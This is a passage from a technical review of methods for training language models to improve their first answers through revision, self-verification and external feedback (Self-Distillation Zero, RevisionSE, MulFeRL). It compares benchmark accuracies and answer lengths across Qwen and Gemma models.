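The distillation phase added only 2.7 and 1.2 points, but it cut Qwen's average answer on AIME 2024 to 3,518 tokens, slightly shorter than before any training. Phrases such as "let me start over" also became less common. The final gain therefore can't come from longer answers or a visible second attempt. The phrase used after right answers probably helped shorten the answers, since the model's rephrased solutions were usually shorter.

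A side experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, tested whether revisions are better training examples than ordinary correct answers. Fine-tuning on about 6,000 of the model's own correct first answers gave an accuracy of 55.2%, while a similar number of correct revisions gave 63.0%. Using revisions without checking that they were correct gave only 52.9%. Revising therefore seems to produce better examples for training the first answer, provided that incorrect revisions are filtered out.

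Reinforcement learning with GRPO did far better on the same puzzle, reaching about 91%. In the main comparison, GRPO had roughly the same token budget as Self-Distillation Zero and made only one pass through the questions, and the researchers acknowledge that more passes might help it. Doubling the number of answers per question raised GRPO's math average only from 51.7% to 52.3%, compared with 57.3% for Self-Distillation Zero. The main comparison therefore shows an advantage for Self-Distillation Zero in short training, which may not last in longer training.

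Self-Distillation Zero's training could continue past the first distillation phase. When the researchers replaced the frozen teacher with the improved learner and repeated the phase, accuracy on one set of math problems rose by at least 3 more points.

### RevisionSE: revising without correct answers

Self-Distillation Zero still needs correct answers to mark the model's attempts. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, asked how much a model can improve with only a set of questions. Their method, RevisionSE, uses different prompts to make one model act as both generator and verifier. The generator writes an answer, and the verifier writes feedback ending in a verdict of correct or incorrect. If the verdict is incorrect, the generator revises the answer, for up to four rounds.

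When the verdict changes from incorrect to correct, the last two answers become a preference pair, with the approved answer as the better one. The researchers use DPO to train the model to favor the better answer in each pair. The training prompt contains only the question, so the model learns to improve its first answer.

The main test used Knights and Knaves, puzzles in which some people always tell the truth and others always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. The researchers trained three Gemma 3 models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight. They also tried a simpler method, SimpleSE, in which the verifier judges separate answers with no revision. The table gives SimpleSE's best result from four settings.

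| Model | Untrained | SimpleSE | RevisionSE | Judged with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

RevisionSE did not improve the smallest model. It fell 4.4 points short of training with correct answers for the middle model and 0.8 points short for the largest. Most of the gain came from the model judging its own answers. Revision added only 1.5 points over SimpleSE for the 4B model and 1.7 for the 12B model.

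The last column also seems to be a low target. Its figure for the 4B model matches the result for SimpleSE with correct answers in place of the verifier, so it includes no revision. Revising with correct answers might score higher.

One round of revision on 100 training puzzles shows why the method depends on the model's ability. The 4B model fixed 27 of its 41 wrong drafts and spoiled 12 of its 59 right ones. The 1B model spoiled about as many answers as it fixed, especially on harder puzzles. The untrained 4B verifier was correct on only 55% of a balanced sample of right and wrong answers, barely better than chance, so many of the training pairs were probably mislabeled.

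Model size alone doesn't determine how much these methods help. Qwen2.5-7B is larger than the Gemma model that gained 11 points, but it rose only from 17.3% to 19.4% with either RevisionSE or SimpleSE. Training with correct answers took it to 30.6%, 11 points higher.

Qi and colleagues suggest that such training mainly makes a model more likely to give solutions it could already find. Three rounds of SimpleSE raised the 4B model's single-attempt accuracy from 31.0% to 44.1%, but raised the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts only from 78.0% to 78.8%. They didn't report this test for RevisionSE.

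### MulFeRL: feedback when every attempt fails

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question if all its sampled answers are wrong, because none is better than average. *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback to get right answers to such questions. The model makes eight attempts at each question. If only some are right, it trains on the eight attempts with ordinary GRPO, and if all are right, it moves on to the next question. If all eight are wrong, GPT-4o reads them and writes one piece of feedback that names the main mistake and suggests steps to fix it, without giving the answer. The model then makes eight new attempts with this feedback at the start of its reasoning. If those are all wrong too, the process repeats once.

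For these new attempts, the model sees the feedback but not its drafts, so they are not quite revisions. If only some are right, GRPO can compare them. If all are right, GRPO again has nothing to compare, so the researchers pair each one with a failed attempt from the previous round and train the model to favor the right one.

Unlike Self-Distillation Zero, MulFeRL makes the successful answer more likely given both the question and the feedback, so answers written without feedback improve only if the training carries over to them. The output format may help, because the model learned to begin its reasoning with a feedback section, which it can fill with its own warnings and plan when nobody supplies feedback.

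Li and colleagues trained two models on 4,000 math problems and tested them on eight sets of math, science and general questions, with one attempt and no outside feedback. These are the average accuracies:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 50.3% |
| GRPO | 39.6% | 61.2% |
| MulFeRL without new attempts after feedback | 39.6% | 61.3% |
| MulFeRL without pairing across rounds | 42.5% | 66.0% |
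| MulFeRL | 46.3% | 68.4% |

The new attempts account for the whole lead of about 7 points over GRPO. The lead remained when every method used the same output format. GPT-4o's feedback helps but isn't essential, since the trained model still reached 65.6% when the untrained Qwen3-4B wrote the feedback. With feedback from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it reached 61.3%, no better than GRPO.

The researchers also varied the number of feedback rounds from zero to five. Accuracy rose quickly over the first few rounds and then leveled off, while the time per training step kept growing. In the main experiment, they used two rounds and trained every reinforcement learning method for 400 steps, so MulFeRL used more computation than GRPO.

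Another control makes the feedback loop look less important. Li and colleagues spent about the same amount on GPT-4o outputs for the models to imitate. The two models then scored 44.1% and 66.2%, only about 2 points below their scores with MulFeRL.

Part of the improvement over the untrained models may also come from learning to finish within the 8,000-token limit rather than from better reasoning. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 46.0% on AIME 2024 in this study and 59.6% in the tests by He and colleagues, who allowed 32,000 tokens. This affects the comparison with GRPO less, since both methods had the same limit.

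### What happens when the revision step disappears

The clearest gain is shorter answers. He et al. had Qwen3-4B draft roughly 1,000 answers to AIME 2024 problems, then revise each one after being told whether it was correct. The table shows accuracy and average answer length.

| Training | Draft | Draft tokens | Revision | Revision tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 3,708 | 60.7% | 5,098 |
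| GRPO | 65.2% | 4,432 | 66.9% | 5,499 |
| Revision phase only | 66.7% | 8,458 | 71.7% | 8,137 |
| Both phases | 68.3% | 3,518 | 73.6% | 3,314 |

After both phases, the trained model's single answer was 7.6 points more accurate than the untrained model's revision and used 60% fewer tokens than that model's draft and revision combined.

The model also kept its ability to revise. Revising added 5.3 points after both phases and 5.0 after the revision phase alone. But this was not intrinsic self-correction, because the prompt indicated whether the draft was right. The study doesn't compare revising with retrying only the wrong answers, which would use the same information. It also doesn't test an ordinary request to check an answer that may already be right.

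Training only on first answers can make a model worse at responding to requests to revise. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes models trained by reinforcement learning on single attempts as "effective solvers but poor revisers". On nearly 70% of the questions that its trained model got wrong five times in a row, the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Self-Distillation Zero may avoid this problem because it teaches revision first, though its distillation phase includes no further practice at writing revisions.

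A better first answer also can't replace information that arrives later, such as a failed test or a user's objection. One round of feedback from GPT-4o raised the accuracy of the MulFeRL-trained Qwen3-4B from 68.4% to 72.1%. The GRPO-trained version gained nearly as much, from 61.2% to 64.8%, so for Qwen3-4B, MulFeRL's lead after feedback came almost entirely from its better first answers. When the feedback was based on a false verdict, accuracy fell below the first-answer level, to 66.2% with MulFeRL and 58.7% with GRPO.

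Removing visible revision may harm models that reason at length before answering. Their reasoning includes false starts that are part of the search for a solution, and a teacher may treat these as errors. He et al. tried self-distillation with worked solutions on a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons this way. Training with the reasoning switched on lowered its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 73.5% to 63.7%, while training with it switched off left accuracy almost unchanged, at 73.3%. They did not run Self-Distillation Zero on such a model.
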